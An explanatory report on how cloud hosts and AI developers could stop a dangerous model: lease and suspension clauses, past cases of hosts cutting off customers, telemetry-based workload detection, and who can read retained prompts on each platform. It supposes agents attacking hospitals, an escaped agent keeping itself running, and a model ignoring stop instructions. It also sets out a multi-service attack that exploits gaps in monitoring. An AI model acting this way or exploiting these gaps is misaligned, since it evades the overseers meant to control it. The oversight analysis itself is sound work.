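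Accounts of the lease's length also seemed to conflict. SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May listed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). About a week later, Musk called it a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted this to mean that either side could give notice only after the 180 days.

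The final prospectus, dated 12 June, suggests a simpler explanation. Either company could end the lease by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the lease would last at least about 180 days. If neither company left early, it would end in May 2029.

The companies have since changed the terms. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, the company now has more than one agreement with SpaceX and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Neither side can give notice of cancellation before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other, and the notice period is still 90 days. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

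SpaceX can use the notice clause without showing that Claude is harming anyone, but it has to wait. A separate harm clause might let it act immediately, or during the months when neither side can cancel. Without one, or some other right to suspend, SpaceX would have to wait until spring under the published terms to do what Musk described.

SpaceX has commercial reasons to want the computing capacity back. It develops a competing model, Grok, and Musk said it might need the capacity "if compute gets super tight", though he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". Musk was due to hold about 82 per cent of the shareholder votes after SpaceX's flotation, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other shareholders would have little power to overrule him. If he demanded a halt on safety grounds, Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether SpaceX just wanted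 the capacity for itself.

SpaceX also has a strong financial reason to leave Claude running. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other uses for the capacity, which would reduce the loss. But to stop Claude, it would still have to give up a customer worth about $5 billion a quarter, based only on evidence it could gather from outside the model.

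Musk's condition, if it is in the contract, gives SpaceX a right to stop a tenant, but his wording does not oblige SpaceX to watch for harm or act on it. A duty to stop a dangerous model would require SpaceX to act when certain evidence appeared, and someone would need to be able to enforce that duty.

Taking back the machines would not necessarily halt Claude. Anthropic planned to use the capacity for inference, but the same models also run on other companies' hardware. A dangerous version might keep running there while customers faced slower service or tighter usage limits.

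"Harm humanity" is also a poor trigger for a contract, because two companies could argue for months about whether it had happened. Negotiated computing deals can be much more exact about commercial failures, such as late chip deliveries, which both sides can verify. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google, which also rents capacity from SpaceX, can cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX misses a September delivery date and still hasn't delivered a month later.

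### The cost of a wrong decision

Under its standard terms, AWS risks fairly little in damages if it suspends the wrong customer. It excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and it limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous 12 months. A suspended customer gets no service credits, which are bill reductions for poor availability, and may owe fees for the period of the suspension. AWS must make a reasonable determination before it suspends anyone, but a customer who proved that AWS had been unreasonable might recover only a small part of its losses.

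CoreWeave would face greater legal risk if it cut off OpenAI without permission. The contract limits most damages and excludes lost revenue, but neither protection covers gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that knowingly breaking the suspension clause was wilful. CoreWeave might reply that it was trying to protect hospitals, and a court would have to decide whether that motive mattered.

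These contracts reduce what a host would have to pay for doing nothing. AWS has a right to suspend dangerous customers but no stated duty to do so, and customers must cover claims that arise from their use of its services. OpenAI's indemnity for unlawful use has no upper limit. But a host can recover only what its customer can pay, and a hospital that signed neither contract could still try to sue the host. CoreWeave also agreed to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from CoreWeave's own negligence, including failures to act, so a host that ignored a clear warning might have to pay some of the cost itself.

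A developer that halts its own model loses revenue while its computing bills continue. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of use. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $184 million a day. Briefly withdrawing one version would cost much less than that, because customers could switch to another version, but a long halt of every Claude model would leave Anthropic paying for idle machines while its customers found other suppliers.

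Even halts aimed at individual customers cost the developer revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. This gives some idea of what strict enforcement could cost, though the estimate doesn't show how much of the use was dangerous.

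Deployers on AWS have one firm duty to stop something, which is to suspend a user immediately once they learn that the user has broken the agreement. The equivalent clause for OpenAI at CoreWeave requires only "commercially reasonable efforts" within a commercially reasonable time. Both clauses are about cutting off a user, so they are of little help when every user is behaving properly and the fault is in the model.

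### What standard terms leave out

None of these contracts requires a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model to warn the host solely for that reason. Nor do they require the host to report a model's suspicious activity if it falls outside the definition of a security incident. Either company may warn the other voluntarily, but in the first hour of an incident its lawyers are likely to be concerned about what it might admit by doing so.

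A request to stop may not get a quick response. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI provides for suspension at OpenAI's request, but the details are in security standards that the public filing lists but omits. The main agreement treats an emailed notice as received 24 hours after it was sent. That is far too slow when an agent is breaking into hospitals, though it is reasonable for an invoice dispute. Anyone who depends on a host to carry out a halt should ask for the emergency procedure and check whether it sets a deadline in minutes or hours.

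The published terms also offer no specific protection to a company that stops a model in good faith and turns out to be wrong. AWS's general limits on liability give it some protection. CoreWeave would need an order from an authority to suspend OpenAI, and would then have to help OpenAI challenge that order if OpenAI wanted to. A host in that position may well wait for the order, even if its engineers already have reason to worry.

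## How hosts have cut off customers before

Since 2010, several infrastructure companies have cut off customers without waiting for an order, usually citing their terms of service. None of those customers was a developer whose AI model had misbehaved, but company statements and court papers record what each host knew, how long it took to act and what the customer did next.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

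On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources said a data centre in the Netherlands held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

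Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. After the Guardian's report, senior executives worried that some staff in Israel might have concealed what they knew during that first review, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

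On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft and the lawyers worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not read the customer's content. The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

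Records of this kind can show that a customer is using a lot of storage in a particular country, but not that the files are recordings of phone calls. The Decoder criticised Microsoft because nobody had examined the data itself. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft confirmed parts of the allegation, but it had not discovered the problem itself, even after an earlier review of this customer.

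Microsoft told Israeli officials of the breach late in the week before Smith's announcement. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Smith's announcement came 50 days after the Guardian's article, and Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article's publication. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Microsoft's action ended the unit's use of certain services but probably came too late to affect the recordings.

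The final report also describes a new channel for employees to anonymously report concerns about how Microsoft's technology is developed or used. A host that has promised not to read its customers' data may have few other ways to learn of misuse before the press reports it.

### Two suspensions that the hosts reversed

Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, than it did against Unit 8200 two months later. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended services including email and cloud access. Nayara complained that the "abrupt and unilateral" suspension had cut it off from its own data, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

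Nobody had accused Nayara of misusing Microsoft's products. According to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Microsoft reportedly suspended its services to comply with the sanctions, while Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor its contract justified the suspension. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to keep providing the services until the dispute was over. On 28 July, the judge gave Microsoft two days to respond but did not order it to restore any services (Delhi High Court, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025).

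Microsoft had restored the services by the next hearing, on 30 July. The judge closed the case that day and left "all rights and contentions of the parties" open, according to the Delhi High Court's copy of his order. A week later he added only that Nayara could send its grievances to Microsoft, which would have to address them. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reports that Nayara afterwards described the result as a decision in its favour. That description is wrong, because the court never decided whether European sanctions entitled Microsoft to cut off a customer in India. The lawsuit may still have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner.

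On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems mistakenly suspended the production account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' applications and had about three million users. The suspension was part of an action against several accounts. Google gave no advance notice, and Railway had done nothing to trigger the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

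Google restored access to the account within seven minutes of receiving an emergency support ticket, but Railway needed about eight hours to get its services working again (webhosting.today, 2026). Customers also lost access to applications that Railway hosted on AWS and on its own machines. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains that these applications kept running throughout, but part of Railway's network depended on Google, and customers could no longer reach them as stored routing information expired.

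An AI agent on one of the machines that stayed up might have gone on working while its owner was unable to reach it.

### AWS and Parler

AWS's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, is the only one of these cases in which a court examined the host's right to act. AWS said that it had received reports for weeks of posts encouraging violence and had repeatedly raised them with Parler. On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler saying that it would suspend the account at 11.59 pm the next day, because Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety", and it did so.

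Parler sued on 11 January, claiming that AWS was secretly helping Twitter, a competitor, and had broken the contract. Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make AWS restore the service while the case continued. Parler had argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) notes that the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend a customer that was in breach, and Parler did not deny that it was. It had acknowledged a backlog of some 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence".

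Parler also claimed that the suspension threatened its survival. Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured forcing AWS to host violent content. Her ruling was preliminary and left Parler free to pursue its claims.

The customer went to court within hours, and the judge left the suspension in place, which offers some reassurance to hosts worried about being sued. But the customer did not dispute that it had breached the contract, and the contract allowed immediate suspension. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has no such clause, and a developer accused of running a dangerous model would probably contest the facts.

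At the time of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Parler was publicly saying it expected to be back online by the end of the month, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*.

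### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare protected Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns, from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. It never hosted the forum. In August 2022 a forum member made a false report to police in Ontario that led to an armed raid on a Canadian trans activist. On 22 August the activist began a campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

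Cloudflare at first refused to block the forum Kiwi Farms. On 31 August 2022 it published a policy of continuing to protect sites with repugnant content unless the law required otherwise. Three days later it blocked the forum. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) that threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". He cited no clause of the contract. The forum's side complained, in a message reproduced in Initial Charge (2022), that Cloudflare had acted without discussion and sent only a vague suspension notice.

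Prince wrote that Cloudflare had alerted law enforcement in several jurisdictions, but that the authorities were responding more slowly than the danger was growing. He wanted a way for infrastructure companies to work quickly with legal authorities when lives were at risk. None existed, so Cloudflare was making "this uncomfortable emergency decision alone".

Prince denied acting directly because of the campaign. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a study of the forum's disruption, concluded that technology firms had given in to public pressure. Prince's own account also gives the campaign an indirect role, since he wrote that it had made the forum's users more aggressive and gave their threats as his reason for acting.

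After the block, the forum stayed online at a Russian address, protected by DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, until that company dropped it on 5 September. Other suppliers then dropped it too. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and again in late October, after Zayo, one of the largest internet network operators, blocked it. It came back both times and ended up with a hosting company founded by its owner. No court ordered any of these companies to act.

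Vu and colleagues collected the forum's entire public history, about 10 million posts, and measured the effect. Posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Roughly 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

### AWS and WikiLeaks

In late 2010 WikiLeaks was using Amazon Web Services' servers while it published secret US diplomatic cables. On 30 November staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked Amazon for an explanation. Amazon had stopped hosting the site by the next morning, according to the committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*. The committee's chairman, Joe Lieberman, urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same.

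AWS denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to stop hosting WikiLeaks. In its statement, which Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) printed in full, AWS cited terms requiring customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that it injured nobody. AWS argued that WikiLeaks did not control the rights to the classified documents, and that WikiLeaks could not have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect innocent people.

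Boing Boing replied that US copyright law does not cover works of the federal government, so it was unclear which rights AWS meant. The risk of injury was a better reason. But AWS gave its explanation only after a senator had announced the result of his staff's inquiry, and many readers concluded that the inquiry had influenced the decision. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the government could not constitutionally have ordered WikiLeaks to stop publishing. If the inquiry did influence Amazon, an informal request achieved something the government could not legally have ordered.

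Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks from its servers in 2010 did not achieve much. Readers could still reach the site from European servers the same day, as PBS's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported. By that Thursday the site had moved to OVH, a French host, on a server WikiLeaks had ordered online with a credit card for less than 150 euros. OVH learned from the press that it was hosting WikiLeaks. When France's industry minister demanded the site's removal, OVH asked judges in Lille and Paris to decide whether the site was legal. The Lille court rejected the application and the Paris court wanted further argument, according to Governance Now's *French web host need not shut down WikiLeaks site* (2010). OVH continued to host the site.

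### How well the cases fit an AI model

| Case | Trigger | Ground the host gave | Notice | Time from trigger to cut-off | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Newspaper investigation | Terms banning mass surveillance | Some days, with a chance to reply | Up to 50 days | Customer had reportedly moved the data already; no court case reported |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions | Sanctions, reportedly | Abrupt, according to Nayara | Within 10 days | Microsoft restored service; court closed the case without deciding it |
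| Google Cloud and Railway, 2026 | Automated action | None reported | None | Immediate | Account back in minutes, services in about 8 hours; no court case reported |
| AWS and Parler, 2021 | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | Breach of acceptable use policy | About a day | 4 days after the riot | Bare-bones site elsewhere; judge refused an injunction |
| Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Activist's campaign | Threat to life; no clause cited | Vague notice | 12 days | Forum returned with half its activity; no court order |
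| AWS and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Inquiry from Senate staff | Rights to content; risk of injury | None reported | About a day | New host within days; French courts did not order removal |

These companies acted quickly once they had decided to. AWS cut off Parler about a day after notifying it, and Cloudflare abandoned a position it had published three days earlier. Lawfare's commentary on the Unit 8200 case argues that private companies, like governments, can now use "kill switches", including to limit what a state does. A host could presumably stop a developer's service just as quickly, if its contract allowed.

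But the times in the table make hosts look faster than they were, because most are measured from when someone outside the company complained publicly. Unit 8200's project with Microsoft grew out of a meeting in 2021. Cloudflare had protected Kiwi Farms for years, and AWS had known about violent posts on Parler for weeks. If an agent were quietly breaking into hospital computer systems from a rented data centre, journalists and campaigners might not notice until the damage was done, so its host would have to act with much less outside warning.

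The hosts' standards are also unclear. Cloudflare insisted that its policy remained in force while it made an exception to it. It had made similar exceptions for the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019, and each time called its own decision dangerous, according to Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*. AWS justified removing WikiLeaks partly with a hard-to-follow theory of ownership. Microsoft cleared the Israeli military in May and cut off part of it in September, though that reversal is easier to defend because the Guardian had supplied new facts. Still, a developer could not use this record to predict what its host would tolerate. A host that responds mainly to public pressure might also halt an unpopular model that does little harm and leave a more dangerous but obscure one running.

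Both arguments are right within limits. The cases are good evidence that hosts can stop a customer and are sometimes willing to, but not that a host would recognise a dangerous model in time.

Part of the reason is that the evidence in speech cases is public. Anyone could read the posts on Parler, and AWS gave the judge examples. A model's misbehaviour may appear only in prompts, answers and actions that the host has promised not to inspect. The Unit 8200 case, which was the slowest, is the closest match in that respect.

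A cooperative developer would make a halt much easier than any of these takedowns. Kiwi Farms' owner worked hard to keep the forum online, and Vu and colleagues concluded that action against one supplier after another is unlikely to succeed unless somebody also stops the people who maintain the site. A developer that wants its own model stopped can ask every host at once, and the hosts don't have to prove a breach or worry much about the developer suing them. AWS, for example, revoked access to Claude Fable 5 at Anthropic's request. But if an agent has escaped and is copying itself, the agent may be keeping itself running, and the developer's cooperation will help less.

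Moving to another host would also affect an agent differently from a forum. Kiwi Farms shrank largely because casual users didn't follow it, and an escaped agent has no such users to lose. But a frontier model needs far more hardware than a 150-euro server, which limits where it can go.

AWS gave Parler about a day's notice, and Microsoft let the Israeli defence ministry respond. Such notice seems fair to a publisher, but an AI agent attacking other companies' systems could do most of its damage in that time. Yet a host that skips these steps is more likely to repeat Google's mistake with Railway. A developer's account resembles Railway's more than WikiLeaks', because many other businesses depend on it. A host could reduce that risk by first cutting off only the workload causing the trouble, if it can identify it, and hearing the customer's objections afterwards.

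## Detecting misbehaviour when developer and host see different data

A host that wants to stop one dangerous workload and leave the rest running has to find it first, usually without reading the model's output. The developer may be able to read all of that output or none of it, depending on how the customer bought the model.

### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that hosts could help governments oversee AI with information they already collect for other reasons. It draws on six interviews with computing providers and on published privacy policies. A host knows who pays for an account and which network addresses its users log in from. Its billing records show what hardware the customer rented and for how long. It also measures power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running properly, and some hosts record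 how hard each chip is working. Hosts don't normally collect a customer's code, data or model settings, and they design their services so that staff cannot inspect this material.

The host can often tell from these records whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training a frontier model in 2024 would have kept tens of thousands of chips under a fairly steady load, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' requests exchanges data with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

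A host can also estimate how much computing a customer has used. The number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip and the rental time, gives an upper limit. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days. A US executive order that has since lapsed required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The host in this example could rule out such a run without looking at any data, because the customer could have done only about a fortieth of it. For inference, the total gives a rough idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast.

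Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software classified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that researchers had mostly generated those workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a real data centre. They also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review from April, added that nobody had systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari reported such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with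 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds new to the software, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent, and 43 per cent is worse than guessing. The software also misclassified about 3 per cent of non-training work as training.

An operator who controls the machines could falsify readings from the chips, so other researchers have measured the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. This result suggests that power alone can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, at least for one chip and very detailed measurements, although the April review had concluded that it could not. The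 evidence for whole buildings is weaker, because *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to test its method on synthetic data.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise a chip's permitted work and flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if each of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 produced false alarms that often, the site would have about 25,000 an hour. A host would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

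The main problem for anyone arranging a halt is that a model breaking into a hospital and a model chasing a late invoice are both doing inference, and better measurements will not distinguish them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that dangerous use would always need enough computing to stand out to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues themselves judged that a host could not single out a dangerous model for shutdown without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped that confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to prove facts about a workload without revealing its contents, might eventually change this.

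Host data is more useful when the misbehaviour changes how the machines are used. If an agent started training a model on servers that a customer had rented for inference, the host might notice within seconds. It might also notice a customer's computing use doubling overnight, or machines rented for an accounting agent opening thousands of connections to hospitals. But if the agent's program runs on the deployer's own machines, the attack traffic leaves from the deployer's network, and the model's host sees only requests for answers.

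### What a developer can see, and what zero data retention removes

A developer that runs its own service can examine prompts, answers and the instructions a model gives to its tools. It can also run classifiers, which are automated checks that score each exchange for signs of harm. Many business customers have asked for zero data retention, which means nobody stores their prompts and answers after the model replies.

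Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer can't compare it with earlier exchanges or with those from other accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be visible only across many requests.

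OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also acknowledges the weakness of checking one exchange at a time, and adds the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. This agreement carries some weight because OpenAI was promoting zero retention as an alternative to its rival's policy.

Anthropic responded by requiring records to be kept for 30 days, on every platform, for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. On a managed service, the rule raised the question of who would keep the records and who would read them.

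### Who reads the prompts on Amazon Bedrock

Before June 2026, Bedrock customers could rely on their prompts staying inside AWS, where the developer could not see them. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale there on 9 June, customers who wanted to use them were required to choose a setting called "provider_data_share". This let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days and possibly reviewed by humans. AWS told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

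Anthropic stated on its own help page that the retained data would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS stored the records and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there, but complained that neither company had given a clear written answer. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June, interrupting the arrangement after three days.

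The rules had changed by September. When Fable 5.1 came out, AWS announced a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS keeps the records in its own systems and Amazon staff do the human review. By November AWS had extended this to Fable 5 and 5.2, and its documentation stated that Bedrock did not support sharing content with developers at all.

| Setting | What AWS keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
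| none | Nothing; Fable is unavailable without an exemption | Nobody |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires | AWS, for safety and abuse prevention |
| aws_review | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | Same as aws_review | AWS; in June, Anthropic as well |

Customers who chose the "provider_data_share" setting in June can leave it in place, so someone checking an account during an incident could easily conclude that Anthropic has the prompts when only AWS does.

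AWS also records only what a customer's settings permit. Each model has its own minimum retention requirement, and Claude Opus 4.8 requires none, so AWS keeps none of its traffic even in an account set to "aws_review". Settings apply to one region at a time, and a project can have a different setting from its account. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the records in whichever region handled the request, so an investigator may have to search several regions.

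The records can have gaps even when retention is on. When Fable's safeguards refuse a request, the customer can send it to Opus 4.8 instead. According to AWS's June documentation, the Opus answer was neither retained nor shared with Anthropic, so a reviewer could have found a suspicious request without seeing the answer.

AWS runs automated checks on all the Fable traffic it keeps, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, though not the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.

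Some customers have a temporary exemption through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's programme for banks, healthcare companies and others with strict rules about who may see their data. On Bedrock, eligible customers get zero data retention until 31 December 2026. AWS will then keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, but the programme is meant to let these customers hold the records in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

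Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which automated tools would search a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The tools would send alerts to the customer, whose staff would investigate, so no Anthropic employee would need to read the prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a statement from Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, welcoming this division of responsibilities: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

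This should work well against stolen credentials, because a company can tell whether it sent a request. It would work badly if the company itself were misusing the model, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exemption in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers also still apply, but they have the weakness that retention was supposed to fix.

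OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also leaves the content under the customer's control. But OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it would at least know that something was wrong and which customer to ask. That would considerably help anyone arranging a halt. When OpenAI described the system in August, it was still testing it with early customers.

### Google's and Microsoft's rules

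Google's rules vary by model and contract. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that for most generative AI services, classifiers check the traffic and Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for its staff to examine. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. These are probably among Google's larger customers, so Google may have no prompts to examine in the cases where a problem could spread furthest.

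The rules are much stricter for other companies' models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, customers agree that Google may store this data outside their accounts and have staff review it where necessary, regardless of any earlier agreement with Google. A customer can avoid this only if the model's developer offers zero retention and approves the project.

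Developers are more involved in monitoring at Google than at AWS. Google's documentation describes automated tools that both Google and the developers run on the logs. It also still says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must share their data with Anthropic, as AWS required in June. However, Anthropic's help page says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Anyone relying on Anthropic to monitor this traffic should ask both companies what data Anthropic receives.

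Google is more lenient with one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It keeps those logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not review them if the customer has a Master Agreement.

Microsoft keeps much less data from the GPT models it runs itself. Automated systems review prompts and answers without storing them, but if they find signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample for its staff to review. Customers with sensitive data may apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which leaves only the automated checks. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers, and it sets stricter conditions for this option on some advanced models.

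For the Claude models in its catalogue, which Anthropic operates, Microsoft holds billing and usage information that it may share with Anthropic.

| Model and platform | Traffic kept | Whose staff may read it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All, up to 30 days | AWS | Nothing |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody, normally | Nothing |
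| Claude Fable and GPT Astra on Google Cloud | All, up to 30 days | Google | Results of its own automated tools; possibly more for Fable 5 |
| GPT in Microsoft Foundry | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | Nothing |
| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | All, at least 30 days | Anthropic, if flagged | Prompts and answers, within its access rules |

### One attack spread over four services

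Suppose someone steals access keys from four unrelated companies and uses Claude Fable 5 to prepare a break-in at a group of hospitals. The thief uses a Bedrock account to ask how the hospitals' remote-login software works, a Google Cloud account to sort a list of hospital employees by job, and a Microsoft Foundry account to fix a faulty login program. On Anthropic's own service, the thief drafts a polite email to the hospitals' finance director. An IT consultant might have good reasons to make any of these requests.

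Anthropic has the prompts from Foundry and from its own service. If its tools compared them, Anthropic could notice that two apparently unrelated companies were interested in the same hospitals. It may also have the Google prompt, depending on how much Google shares. AWS has the Bedrock prompt, but would have little reason to look at it unless a classifier flagged it. Microsoft can see that one customer's usage has changed, but not what the customer asked.

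Anthropic is therefore best placed to connect the four pieces, though it has at most three of them. AWS could supply the fourth without sharing any prompts. Anthropic could give AWS the hospitals' name and the network addresses the thief used, and AWS could search the past 30 days of Bedrock traffic and tell Anthropic if it found a match. AWS could then suspend that account while Anthropic blocked the other accounts under its control. But these companies' abuse-monitoring rules don't commit any of them to answering such a request, let alone within an hour.

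They might also hesitate for legal reasons. Google's addendum, for example, allows it to use a project's prompts only to ensure the safe and compliant use of Advanced AI in relation to that project. Google's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this covers helping AWS find a thief in another company's account.

If the Bedrock customer had zero data retention, AWS would have no records to search, because the prompt would have passed one real-time check and not been kept. Under the finished version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records would be in the customer's own storage, and Anthropic or AWS would have to persuade the customer to search them.

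A fault in the model might be easier for Anthropic to detect than this attack. Suppose Fable ignored an instruction to stop in one of every 50,000 long tasks. A customer who saw it happen once might dismiss it as a bug, and AWS's reviewers might not report it either, because they are looking for customers who break the rules. But Fable also runs on Anthropic's own service, where Anthropic could count the cases. Being unable to see what happens on Bedrock would matter mainly if something specific to Bedrock, or to how its customers used Fable, triggered the fault.

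### Whether developers should see the prompts

The privacy case against the June rules was partly that they broke the promise of neutrality that had made Bedrock attractive. Securosis argued that AWS had been a neutral party between customers and developers, and that without that, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Once Anthropic could read the data, it became another company that customers had to name in their privacy records and cover in their contracts. A healthcare customer quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* had an agreement with AWS that met its legal needs for patient data, but had no such agreement with Anthropic.

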